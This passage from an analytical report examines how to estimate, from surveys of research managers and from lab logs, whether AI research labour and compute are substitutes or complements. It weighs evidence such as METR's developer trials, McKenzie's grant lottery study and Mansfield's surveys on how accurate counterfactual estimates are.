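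The kind of measurement also affects how much the result depends on σ. Kwa applies the constant-elasticity function to a single researcher too, whose inputs are code and everything else, with half the time spent on each before AI. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the researcher's total output rises 2.2-fold with a σ of 0.5 and 4.5-fold with a σ of 2. But if the researcher produces eight times as much code, total output rises between 2.75-fold and 2.91-fold over the same range of σ. The second measurement includes the effect of people moving their time towards or away from coding, so it already contains some information about substitution. The results agree so closely partly by luck, because the first-order effect of σ vanishes when code output rises about 7.4-fold.

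A survey could use the same idea by asking managers what their teams would do differently with twice the researchers, such as how many experiments they would run and at what size. Managers may find this easier to answer than a question about the pace of progress. However, turning the answers into σ would require assuming that teams divide their time in the way that produces the most progress, which they don't always do.

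### What a larger change adds

The derivation works for any change that is the same size in all three parts. For a tenfold change, 10 replaces 2 in the equation, ν becomes log c ÷ log 10, and the product test stays the same.

A larger change makes the test much more sensitive. If the manager's answers to the doubling questions are 1.3, 1.5 and 2, the third is 2.6 per cent above the product of the other two. For a tenfold change, the same beliefs imply answers of 2.2, 3.5 and 10, and the third is 32 per cent above the product. On a log scale, this gap grows roughly with the square of the log of the change, so it is about 11 times as large for a tenfold change as for a doubling. Even if answers to the tenfold questions were five times as noisy, those questions would still separate substitutes from complements better.

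The answers could easily be that noisy, or consistently too low because of the insensitivity to scale described earlier. Forethought's interviewees imagined having 900 times the labour, and their estimates of the overall speed-up differed by a factor of ten.

A fourfold change is a reasonable compromise. It makes the gap four times as large as a doubling does, and at the growth rates Cunningham and colleagues cite, a leading company's staff grows fourfold in about 15 to 24 months. If a survey has room for only one extra question, repeating part A with ten times the researchers still helps. A manager who answered 1.3 for a doubling should then answer about 3.3 if σ is 6.6, 2.4 if it is 1 and 2.2 if it is 0.82. The extra question therefore identifies strong substitutes fairly well but can barely distinguish a σ of 1 from one of 0.82.

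### Why a doubling says little about a thousandfold change

Forecasters shouldn't rely on the extrapolated numbers in the last column of the rounding table. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. He calls extrapolating from that to several orders of magnitude "heroic". Economists chose the constant-elasticity function largely because its mathematics is convenient, and nobody has tested it over such a range. Survey answers about a doubling cover a similarly narrow range, and the doubling is hypothetical.

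One reason the formula might fail is that companies change how they work. Davidson notes that estimates over longer periods tend to show easier substitution. He cites the economist Chad Jones's suggestion that firms can't use a sudden influx of workers well at first, but eventually invent methods that suit the larger workforce. A lab with a thousand times the labour might learn to get more from small experiments or to stop bad ones early. It could also shift towards research that needs less compute. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate its own development, leaves out any such shift, but Eli Lifland allows for one when he adjusts the model's output. Partly for that reason, he raises the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 per cent.

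The labour would also be different, because Part A asks about adding people like the existing staff, while AI systems doing research could become faster and more capable as well as more numerous. Davidson mentions a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best employee instead of its median one. If that is even roughly right, asking about doubling ordinary staff leaves out much of what forecasters are worried about.

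These arguments suggest that σ may be higher for a huge increase in labour than for a doubling. But a lab could run out of ways to save compute. Once it has chosen the best experiments and designed them as well as possible, more thinking would help little until the results came in.

The weight on labour also matters more as the change grows. Davidson calls this parameter less important for his purposes and sets it to 0.5, which with a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of 32 times the current pace. With a weight of 0.4 the ceiling would be 13 times the current pace, and with 0.6 it would be 98 times. A small error in part A of a doubling question could easily produce any of these weights.

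Davidson thinks that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that the exact value within that range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. His formula suggests that it matters sooner. For a thousandfold increase in labour, the formula gives a speed-up of 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if ρ is 0.

### Reasoning from a slower company

Greenblatt and Lifland's argument about a lab with less labour compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company, with 4,000 researchers and engineers working for a year. SlowCorp has 800, none better than NormalCorp's median, and they have only a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 workers as good as the best humans, who fit 50 years of work into the year.

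Greenblatt and Lifland think NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time or less. They argue that the step up to AutomatedCorp should therefore speed up progress by a factor of at least 10, and their best guess is 20. They made the increase in headcount fiftyfold and the decrease only fivefold because larger workforces are harder to coordinate.

In the constant-elasticity function, whether a cut and an increase have equally large effects is itself a question about σ. The table shows the effects of a fiftyfold change in labour, with equal weights and constant returns:

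| Elasticity of substitution | Slowdown from a fiftieth of the labour | Speed-up from 50 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26 | 2.0 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 16 |

The two effects are the same size only when σ is 1. Someone who believes in a compute bottleneck can accept that SlowCorp would make very little progress and still expect only a small speedup at AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss a similar objection using the example of a wheat farm, which would lose most of its crop if it had a hundredth of the water but would hardly benefit from a hundred times as much.

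They doubt that AI research is at such a point. The compute available to researchers grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 or so years after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system. If labour and compute were strong complements, one of them should have become almost useless along the way. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. Those aliens could make the same bottleneck argument, and human researchers would prove them wrong.

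The main reply is that raw compute may be the wrong input to count. Small experiments don't always predict what will work in a large model, so a lab may need experiments close in size to its biggest training runs. Whitfill and Wu estimate how many such experiments a lab can run by dividing research compute by training compute. Since models have grown along with the supply of chips, the number of these experiments has changed far less than compute has, and data from the past decade may not show what happens when labour becomes abundant relative to it. Davidson responds that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments must have fallen, yet progress in algorithms did not slow. That is evidence against a hard limit, but the number of researchers was also growing quickly, which could have hidden a milder one.

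The estimated slowdown from a drastic cut is also an unreliable guide to the speed-up, because it probably includes some disruption from the cut itself. Today's labs have built their methods around the staff and chips they have, including training runs that last longer than SlowCorp's week. SlowCorp might do badly simply because those methods don't suit it. A lab that had always been short of people would have automated more of its work years ago, and its progress is very hard to guess.

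The comparison is still useful as a survey question. A surveyor could ask each person how fast their work would go, as a multiple of its current speed, with a tenth of the labour and with ten times the labour, then multiply the two answers. A product of 1 implies a σ of 1, a lower product implies complements and a higher one implies substitutes. With equal weights and constant returns, a σ of 0.5 gives a product of 0.33 and a σ of 2 gives 1.9. This method needs no question about compute, so it is a good check on parts A to C.

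### Averaging different people's answers

Suppose five managers estimate the multiplier for twice the researchers, and they answer 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 2 and 10. The average depends greatly on how the surveyor calculates it:

| Method | Result | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.3 | Some answers may be careless or based on a misunderstanding |
| Average of the months, converted to a multiplier | 1.6 | The answers describe equal pieces of work done one after another |
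| Geometric mean | 2.03 | All the answers are serious estimates of the same quantity, and errors are proportional |
| Arithmetic mean | 3.12 | The answers describe separate teams whose progress adds up |

For a small survey of managers at one company, the median is usually the best headline figure. It would still be 1.3 if the highest answer were 3 or 100. But it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle, so it would be a poor choice if the person who said 10 knew something the rest didn't.

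The geometric mean is the fifth root of the five answers multiplied together. It suits estimates that are as likely to be twice the truth as half of it, and it is equivalent to averaging the elasticities. Here the average labour elasticity would be 1.02, although three of the five managers' answers imply less than 0.4. Without the answer of 10, the geometric mean falls to 1.36. Since one person's answer accounts for most of the result, the surveyor should ask that person to explain it before using it.

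The arithmetic mean is right when the answers describe different things. Suppose the five managers run equally productive, independent teams, and each answered correctly about their own team. Doubling every team's staff would then make the company progress 3.12 times as fast. If the teams differ in size, the surveyor should weight each answer by the team's share of the company's progress. But when all five managers are estimating the same multiplier for the whole company, the arithmetic mean gives the highest answer far too much influence.

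Surveyors who ask for answers in months can average them without noticing that they have chosen one kind of average over another. The five answers correspond to 10.9, 10, 9.2, 6 and 1.2 months, which average 7.5 months, or a multiplier of 1.6. It is safer to convert each answer to a multiplier first and then deliberately choose which kind of average to use.

### Calculating substitution person by person

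For σ, the surveyor should solve the equation for each manager and only then combine the results. Suppose one manager's team mostly designs new algorithms and another's mostly tests ideas on large models:

| | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Twice both | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.86 |
| Second manager | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.86 |
| Arithmetic mean of the answers | 1.45 | 1.45 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
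| Geometric mean of the answers | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.0 | 0.92 |

Both managers believe that labour and compute are complements, but the average of their answers implies substitutes. They disagree about which input matters more, and averaging turns that disagreement into an apparent belief that one input can easily replace the other. Geometric means keep the elasticity below 1 in this case but still don't recover the 0.86. Medians can also mislead, because the median answers to the three parts may come from three different people.

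The surveyor should take the median of the individual σ values, not the mean, because a manager who describes near-perfect substitutes can have a σ in the hundreds. Some managers' answers will give no valid σ. If this is because c is too low relative to a and b, as with the answer of 1.7 in the rounding table, dropping the manager would bias the results towards complements. The surveyor should first ask the manager to recheck the three answers. If they don't change, the surveyor can count the manager at the substitutes end when finding the median, and report the number of such cases. If c is lower than a or b alone, the manager has said that extra resources would slow the company down, and has probably misread the question.

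### Reporting the disagreement

When there are only a few respondents, a full list of their answers is clearest. With more, the surveyor can give the median, the range containing the middle half of the answers, and the lowest and highest answers. For the five managers, the middle half runs from 1.2 to 2 and the full range from 1.1 to 10. For σ, it also helps to report how many respondents have a value below 1, how many have one above 1, and how many have no valid value.

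A standard error can't replace this, because it measures how precisely the survey has estimated the average and shrinks as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as ever. Each person's own uncertainty is separate from the disagreement between people. If a manager gives an 80 per cent range for each part, the surveyor can draw many sets of three answers from those ranges and solve for σ each time. For most managers, the results will probably fall on both sides of 1, and the surveyor should report that instead of a single value. Drawing the three answers independently will exaggerate the uncertainty, though, because someone who is too optimistic about part A is probably too optimistic about part C as well.

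Forecasters often replace a list of answers with a smooth curve. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used an internal poll to set one multiplier in a model of AI progress and represented it with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the multiplier follows a bell curve. This distribution suits positive numbers that vary by large factors, but fitting it to the five managers' answers gives a 22 per cent chance that doubling the researchers would slow progress, which none of them said. Fitting it instead to the gains of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1 and 9 rules out a slowdown, because a lognormal variable can't fall below zero.

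If the answers go into a larger model, the forecaster should keep each person's α, ν and σ together. A model that can run many simulations with different parameter settings, such as the AI Futures Project's, could pick one respondent at random for each run. Suppose three managers all answered 1.3 for part A and 1.5 for part B, but gave 1.8, 1.95 and 2.0 for part C. The median σ is 1, which implies that 900 times the labour would make progress 13 times as fast. The managers' individual answers imply speedups of 121, 13 and 5.3 times, with a median of 13 and a mean of 46. The formula is unreliable that far from a doubling, but reporting only the 13 would hide how far apart the managers are.

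## How accurate such answers have been when they could be checked

Nobody seems to have doubled an AI laboratory's researchers or computing power and compared the result with what its managers had predicted. The evidence on accuracy comes from other changes, such as giving programmers AI tools or giving business owners money. Checking an answer requires finding out what would have happened without the change. The best way is to assign the change by lottery, because the losers show, on average, what would have happened to the winners without it.

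### Programmers and their AI tools

The closest test is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to complete 246 real tasks on large open-source software projects to which they regularly contributed. They had worked on these projects for an average of five years. The programmers first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly assigned whether they could use AI on that task.

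The programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24 per cent. After the trial, they thought it had cut the time by 20 per cent. In fact, tasks took 19 per cent longer when the programmers could use AI, so even their estimate in hindsight was wrong by 39 percentage points.

The programmers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.80), but they had worked 0.84 times as fast with it (1 ÷ 1.19), so their estimate was about 1.5 times the measured figure. The trial was too small to measure the slowdown precisely, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent more time. Across that interval, the programmers' estimate was between 1.3 and 1.7 times the actual figure.

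An error of this size would make an answer to part B useless. A manager whose true multiplier for twice the compute was 1.4 would answer 2.1, which would raise the implied elasticity from 0.49 to 1.07.

Taking part in the trial barely improved the programmers' estimates. They each completed about 15 tasks, roughly half with AI, and wrote down how long each took. But they never did the same task both with and without AI, and with so few tasks, all of different difficulty, a slowdown of 19 per cent would have been hard to notice.

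Screen recordings suggest another reason for the error. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and one programmer lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and solving it himself. Some also said working with AI took less effort, so they may have judged how hard they had worked instead of how long. Research with plenty of chips probably feels easier too, since nobody has to queue, and a manager could mistake that for faster progress.

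Outside experts were even further off. Becker and colleagues described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, who predicted that AI would cut the time by 39 and 38 per cent respectively. Earlier experiments on set coding tasks had found speed-ups of 21 and 56 per cent, and the experts may have expected similar gains on large, mature projects. Most could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast, but the payment rule was lenient enough that someone who predicted a 38 per cent cut would still have earned about $20.

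The programmers were much better at judging which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. This shows that they knew their projects well, but not that they could tell which tasks AI would speed up, because a big task usually takes a long time with or without AI.

The programmers reported the measured times themselves, but they did so task by task, and Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown with other measures. The programmers may also have done more work on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47 per cent more code per hour of forecast work, although that difference could be due to chance. Extra work would matter if the question had been about value, but the programmers had estimated time, so their answers were still wrong.

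METR (2025) considers its finding that people estimate AI speed-ups badly much more robust than its finding that AI slows programmers down. The slowdown applied to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their projects unusually well, and METR suspected even then that it might not hold more widely.

### When programmers refuse to work without AI

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, using newer AI tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR estimates that AI cut the time taken by the returning programmers by 18 per cent, with an interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. For the new programmers, it estimates a 4 per cent cut, with an interval from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase.

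METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its trial very weak evidence of how much. Many programmers now declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI.

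One participant admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If a programmer had one task like that and ten others that took 2 hours with or without AI, all eleven would take 40 hours without AI and 22 hours with it, a multiplier of 1.8. A trial that included only the other ten would show no effect.

The second trial suggests the slowdown is out of date, but it can't show whether people have become better at estimating the gain. Some programmers reported very high speed-ups. Because the trial was especially likely to miss the tasks on which AI helped most, those reports could look exaggerated next to its results even if they were accurate. METR's later survey of technical workers can't settle the question either, because most of its answers couldn't be checked against a measured effect.

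Even the time spent on a task has become hard to define, because some programmers work on another task while an AI agent finishes the first. They told METR they had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

A laboratory that checked answers about compute would probably have the same problem. The teams with the most to gain from extra chips would be the least willing to join a lottery that could leave them without any, and a team that lost might put off its largest experiments until the trial ended. METR still thinks well-chosen questions, combined with studies of how people spend their time, could produce useful evidence.

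### Winning or losing a grant

A grant resembles part C more than AI tools do, because the recipient can spend it on people, equipment or both. *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (McKenzie, 2017) studied a business plan competition in Nigeria that awarded $34 million at random, about $50,000 to each winner. Surveys over five years found that winners were more likely to start a firm and keep it going, had higher sales and profits, and employed more people.

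In a second paper, *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, McKenzie asked the participants to imagine the opposite result. Losers estimated the chance that they would be running a firm if they had won, and how many employees and what monthly sales they would have. Winners answered the same questions about losing.

Because winners and losers had been chosen at random, McKenzie could compare each group's average guess with the other group's average result. If winners averaged eight employees and losers four, for example, accurate guesses would average eight among losers imagining they had won and four among winners imagining they had lost. The method can't show whether any one person's answer was right.

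The losers were fairly accurate about how much winning would have raised their chances of running a firm. McKenzie warns that this may have been an easy question, since the real effect was close to the largest possible. If nearly every winner runs a firm, a loser can't overestimate the chance by much, because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. But the losers greatly overestimated how much the grant would have helped their firms grow. Neither the number of employees nor a research multiplier has such an upper limit.

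Winners, too, overestimated how much the grant had helped their firms survive and grow, which means they were too pessimistic about how they would have managed without it. Receiving the grant had not shown them what the alternative was like.

People who enter business plan competitions are probably more optimistic than most, which may explain the losers' high hopes for their firms. Optimism is a weaker explanation for the winners' answers, because an optimist should also expect to do well without a grant. Perhaps the winners remembered what they had bought with the money and didn't consider what they would have done without it. A manager asked about having half the compute could make the same mistake by listing the experiments the team could not have run and forgetting the smaller ones it would have tried instead.

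The answers also failed to show which groups of participants had gained most from winning. McKenzie's result is therefore a reason for surveyors at AI companies to doubt the differences between multipliers, even if they already accept that all the multipliers are too high. Even if managers in one department expect more from extra chips than managers in another, the chips may not achieve more in the first department.

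If managers exaggerate in both directions, asking about half the compute as well as twice the compute won't remove the bias, since both answers will make the elasticity look too high. The substitution test that multiplies the speed with a tenth of the labour by the speed with ten times the labour should be less biased. Suppose the true answers are 0.32 and 3.2. If people exaggerate both by a factor of 1.5, they will say 0.21 and 4.8, and the product will still be about 1. But the errors cancel only if people exaggerate both effects by the same factor, and nobody has checked whether they do.

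### Energy costs and research budgets

Energy researchers have asked experts a question closer to parts A to C. The experts estimate what a technology will cost in some future year if research budgets stay the same and if they grow. Suppose an expert expects solar panels to cost $1 per watt with the current budget and $0.80 with twice the budget. The implied elasticity of cost with respect to research spending is log 0.8 ÷ log 2, or about −0.32.

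*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared cost forecasts for six energy technologies with their actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts, and the others came from statistical models that assumed costs fall by a steady percentage either each year or each time total production to date doubles.

The models did better than the experts overall, but both underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector.

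The experts were answering a different kind of question from the programmers and business owners. They were predicting how far costs would fall for any reason, including reasons that had little to do with research budgets. They could have underestimated that fall and still overestimated how much extra research money would add to it, so their pessimism doesn't necessarily conflict with the exaggeration in the other two groups.

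The comparison with 2019 costs can't test the second judgement, because only one budget was tried. If solar panels end up at $0.50 per watt, the expert in the example was too pessimistic. But nobody learns whether doubling the budget would have lowered the price to $0.40, which would make the expert exactly right about the value of research, or made no difference. Similarly, a manager who badly underestimates next year's progress could still give an accurate multiplier.

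The six technologies also provide less evidence than six independent tests would. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, one of the paper's authors points out that the technologies are correlated and that the study covers one particular period. If the same policies made several technologies cheaper, an expert who didn't foresee those policies would have been wrong about all of those technologies.

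Meng and colleagues also found that experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models did for costs in 2030. Research managers' 80 per cent ranges could plausibly be too narrow as well. A surveyor can check this with a few seed questions. If the ranges are well calibrated, about four in five should contain the true value.

Experts' forecasts can also change quickly with recent events. After 2015, wind power became cheaper much faster than experts surveyed that year had predicted. When researchers repeated the survey in 2020, experts expected costs in 2050 to be half what the earlier survey had predicted, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. That was a sensible response to five years of new evidence, but it also means that managers' answers may depend heavily on when a surveyor asks, for instance on whether the company has just made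 a breakthrough with a large new cluster of chips.

### What faster projects cost, and what firms owe to universities

Decades before the AI surveys, Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked firms counterfactual questions about research. *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) used one set of these questions to study how the cost of developing 29 new products depended on how quickly the firms developed them.

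Forecasters can convert a trade-off between time and cost into the kind of elasticity they need. Suppose finishing a project 10 per cent sooner would raise its total cost by 20 per cent. The firm's monthly spending would be a third higher (1.2 ÷ 0.9) and its pace 11 per cent higher (1 ÷ 0.9), so the elasticity of pace with respect to spending is log 1.11 ÷ log 1.33, or 0.37. Project managers may find a question about this trade-off easier than part C, because they often have to decide whether meeting an earlier deadline is worth the money.

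Mansfield and colleagues also calculated the most profitable duration for each firm's project, assuming its managers' estimates were correct, and compared this with how long the project actually took. The comparison is a useful check on the firms' decisions but a poor check on the estimates, because a project might take longer than the most profitable time if the managers misjudged the cost of speed or if it simply ran late. To test the estimates directly, a firm would have had to develop the same product at two different speeds.

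In *Academic research and industrial innovation*, Mansfield (1991) put his best-known counterfactual question to research executives at 76 large American firms: what share of their new products and processes could they not have developed without a delay of a year or more if there had been no academic research in the past 15 years? On average, they answered 11 per cent of new products and 9 per cent of new processes. The share of products ranged from 1 per cent in the oil industry to 27 per cent in the drug industry. The firms thought that, without the academic work, these innovations would have arrived at least nine years later on average.

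Mansfield checked parts of these answers against other sources. For five of the seven industries, he multiplied three numbers: total sales, the share of sales that came from new products, and the share of new products that had needed academic research. The second number came from a separate business survey. The results were close to the sales of such products that firms had reported in his own survey. But the third number was the executives' own estimate, so the agreement supports their sales figures but doesn't show whether the products had needed the research.

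He also compared his results with an earlier study of 121 innovations, which traced about 7 per cent of them to inventions made at universities. His figure should be higher, because a product can depend on academic findings even if no university invented it. The average time between the research and the product was almost the same in the two studies, at 7.2 and 7.0 years. This comparison, too, covers only what happened, and nobody could observe the nine-year delay because academic research never stopped.

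Mansfield warned that such estimates could contain large errors, and used an average delay of eight years instead of nine to calculate society's return from academic research, which came to 28 per cent a year. He reports that the return would change relatively little if the average delay were only three years. His formula would then give about 20 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a delay of one year. Later years matter less because benefits further in the future are worth less today. His conclusion that academic research pays well would therefore hold even if the executives' answers were far too high, but not if the true delay were as short as a year. A forecaster could look for conclusions about AI that depend as little on the exact answers, but conclusions about whether labour and compute are substitutes depend on them more heavily.

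Webre (1993), in *A Review of Edwin Mansfield's Estimate of the Rate of Return*, examined the work for the US Congressional Budget Office. He found Mansfield's assumptions generally sensible but the central judgement very subjective, because it is so hard to say how long research would take. He argued that slightly different wording might have produced results closer to those of earlier studies. He also stressed, as Mansfield had pointed out, that the 28 per cent is the return on all academic research together, not on an extra dollar of it. Similarly, a manager's belief that a laboratory would achieve almost nothing without compute doesn't show how much it would gain from doubling its compute.

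Mansfield later repeated the survey with 77 firms and innovations from 1986 to 1994. According to AcaWiki's summary of the repeat, *Academic research and industrial innovation*, the firms again said that more than 10 per cent of their new products and processes could not have been created without recent academic research. This consistency doesn't show that the answers are accurate, because executives could have given universities too much or too little credit both times.

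### Spending a tax rebate

People answered more accurately when asked what they had done with a tax rebate. In 2008, the US government sent households their rebates on dates set by the last digits of their Social Security numbers, so the timing was effectively random. Parker and Souleles (2019), in *Reported Effects versus Revealed-Preference Estimates*, compared households' accounts of how they had used the money with how much their recorded spending rose when it arrived. Households that said they had mostly spent the rebate had increased their spending by more than those that said they had mostly saved it or paid off debts.

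A household that says it spent the rebate is also making a counterfactual claim, that it would otherwise have spent less. But the claim is about its own recent decision, and the household doesn't have to predict what would have happened beyond its own budget. The nearest equivalent for a research manager is probably to ask what the team did with its last block of chips. The manager should know whether the team ran more experiments, ran larger ones or barely used the chips, even if nobody knows how much progress resulted.

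### Direction, size and ranking

People usually get the direction of an effect right. The programmers were the exception, but the true effect was small enough that a moderate overestimate made a slowdown look like a speed-up. Doubling an AI laboratory's compute will almost certainly help it, so few managers will be wrong about that. They could more easily be wrong about whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements, because even rounding can reverse that result.

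Mistakes about the size of an effect are much more common. Programmers overestimated the effect of AI, and business owners, both those who won the lottery and those who lost, overestimated how much a grant helps a firm grow. These studies suggest that managers' multipliers are more likely to be too high than too low. They are a poor guide to how much too high, because one covers 16 programmers using a tool and the other covers business owners spending cash.

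People seem to rank things correctly when they have been able to observe them. Programmers had seen how long similar tasks took, and households had seen where their money went. The business owners failed when they had to compare gains, which nobody can see. McKenzie's result therefore makes it less certain that managers can compare the value of extra staff and extra chips better than they can estimate either one. However, he compared different groups receiving the same grant, not different resources going to the same team.

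People can know both the work and the change well and still misjudge the change's effect. The programmers had spent years on their projects and used AI for half their tasks in the trial, and the winners in Nigeria had received the grant themselves. But neither group could clearly see how the same work would have gone without the AI or the grant. Managers at a fast-growing AI company are in much the same position, because they have seen compute rise for several years but have never seen how the same year would have gone with less. Someone who has watched similar teams receive different numbers of chips, for reasons unrelated to how promising their work was, should be able to give a better answer, though no study has tested this.

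A laboratory could test parts A to C directly by copying the Nigerian study. It would ask the managers of many similar teams what they would achieve in the next year with their usual chips and with twice as many, then double the chips of a randomly chosen half. If a typical team's progress differs from the average by a factor of about 1.6, and the managers predict a multiplier of 1.5, the laboratory would need about 80 teams in each half to have a good chance of detecting that the true multiplier is only 1.2. It would need fewer if it compared each team with its own progress in the previous year, but only to the extent that last year's progress predicts this year's.

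## What logged inputs and outputs show on their own

Until a laboratory runs such a test, forecasters can use the data it already logs. These data cover real changes in staff and compute, so nobody has to imagine hypothetical ones. But they record only what happened, so estimating what would have happened with different resources requires further assumptions.

### What a laboratory can log

| Record | What it measures badly |
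|---|---|
| Headcount by role | Ability, hours worked, and how much help each person gets from AI |
| Experimental compute | Whether the chips did anything useful, and where experiments end and final training begins |
| Compute spent on AI agents | The value of the agents' work, since an agent that is stuck can use as much as one that succeeds |
| Experiments run | Size and importance, since a five-minute test counts as much as a month-long run |
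| Code merged | Quality, and whether anybody needed the code |
| Benchmark results | Research progress as distinct from larger training runs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Discoveries that have not yet reached a trained model |

Headcount is becoming a worse measure of research labour as AI takes over more of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research and development AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a newsletter article. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself produced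 some of the ratings behind the figure. If the company's research sped up over those six months, a forecaster who had data only on its headcount and chips might wrongly credit the chips for the speedup.

Counting what agents produce can mislead just as badly. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the median employee in a legal role, the increase was 13-fold, which is probably much more than their productivity grew.

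Of the output records, algorithmic efficiency is closest to the subject of parts A to C, but measuring it requires comparing models at a fixed level of performance. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, could define that level. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A lab that moved its best people from the first stage to the second would therefore seem to have slowed down if judged by loss alone.

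That omission could be large. Reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its capabilities index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

### OpenAI's November 2026 report

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published a second report on how AI is speeding up its research. It divides its measures into three groups:

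- inputs: the use of AI agents, that use relative to the cost of human labour, and how researchers divide their time;
- process: research activity, and what researchers think of working with AI;
- outputs: lines of code changed, experiments, and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A lab could double the code it writes and the experiments it runs and learn nothing new, so of the three outputs, only the index comes close to measuring progress. The report's list of inputs also omits headcount and experimental compute, the two quantities that parts A and B vary.

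In October, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and the median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day at OpenAI's public prices. That would be $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, though it presumably costs OpenAI less than it would charge a customer. In September, OpenAI had reported 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday in mid-August, and median use worth more than $600 a day. Running time therefore less than doubled in two months, while the value of the median researcher's use rose up to fourfold. One figure is an average and the other a median, but a forecaster who needed a single growth rate for AI labour would still have trouble choosing between them.

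Running time is also a poor guide to how much labour the agents replace. OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team's headcount they would trade for three months of access to the best agents, and The Rundown AI reports a median answer of 40 per cent. If 60 per cent of a team could do as much with agents as the full team could without them, agents would multiply each remaining person's work by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. The multiplier would be 6.7 if an agent's workday were as good as a person's, so an agent workday would be worth about 12 per cent of a human one. This estimate is rough because it combines a median opinion about a hypothetical trade with an average running time.

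OpenAI also estimated how often agents finished a delegated task without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. But the mix of tasks also changed, and researchers may have got better at choosing which ones to delegate, so the gain can't all be credited to better agents. The people OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

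In its September report, OpenAI expected progress to lag behind code and experiments. It also expected the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time. Compute might matter more as other bottlenecks eased. The report counts everyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so its averages per researcher don't describe the staff that part A would double.

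### Why logs rarely separate people from compute

OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. The increase coincided with wider use of coding agents, but OpenAI points out that its compute had also grown a lot, so the extra experiments could have come from faster coding, more chips or both.

The same problem affects staff and compute over longer periods. Suppose a lab triples both every year, and the pace of its progress is proportional to labour^0.5 × compute^0.5. Exponents of 0.2 and 0.8, or any other pair that adds up to 1, would fit its records equally well. In practice the two don't grow at exactly the same rate, but the estimates then depend on small departures from the trend. If the logarithms of the two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of each exponent is about seven times as large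 as it would be if they were uncorrelated. More years of records help only if staff and compute sometimes grow at different rates.

A third trend makes this worse. Improvements probably became harder to find over the same period, and the extra resources made up for it. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year, at a fairly steady rate, while staff and compute also roughly tripled each year. Simply comparing the inputs with the pace of progress would suggest that tripling resources made no difference to that pace.

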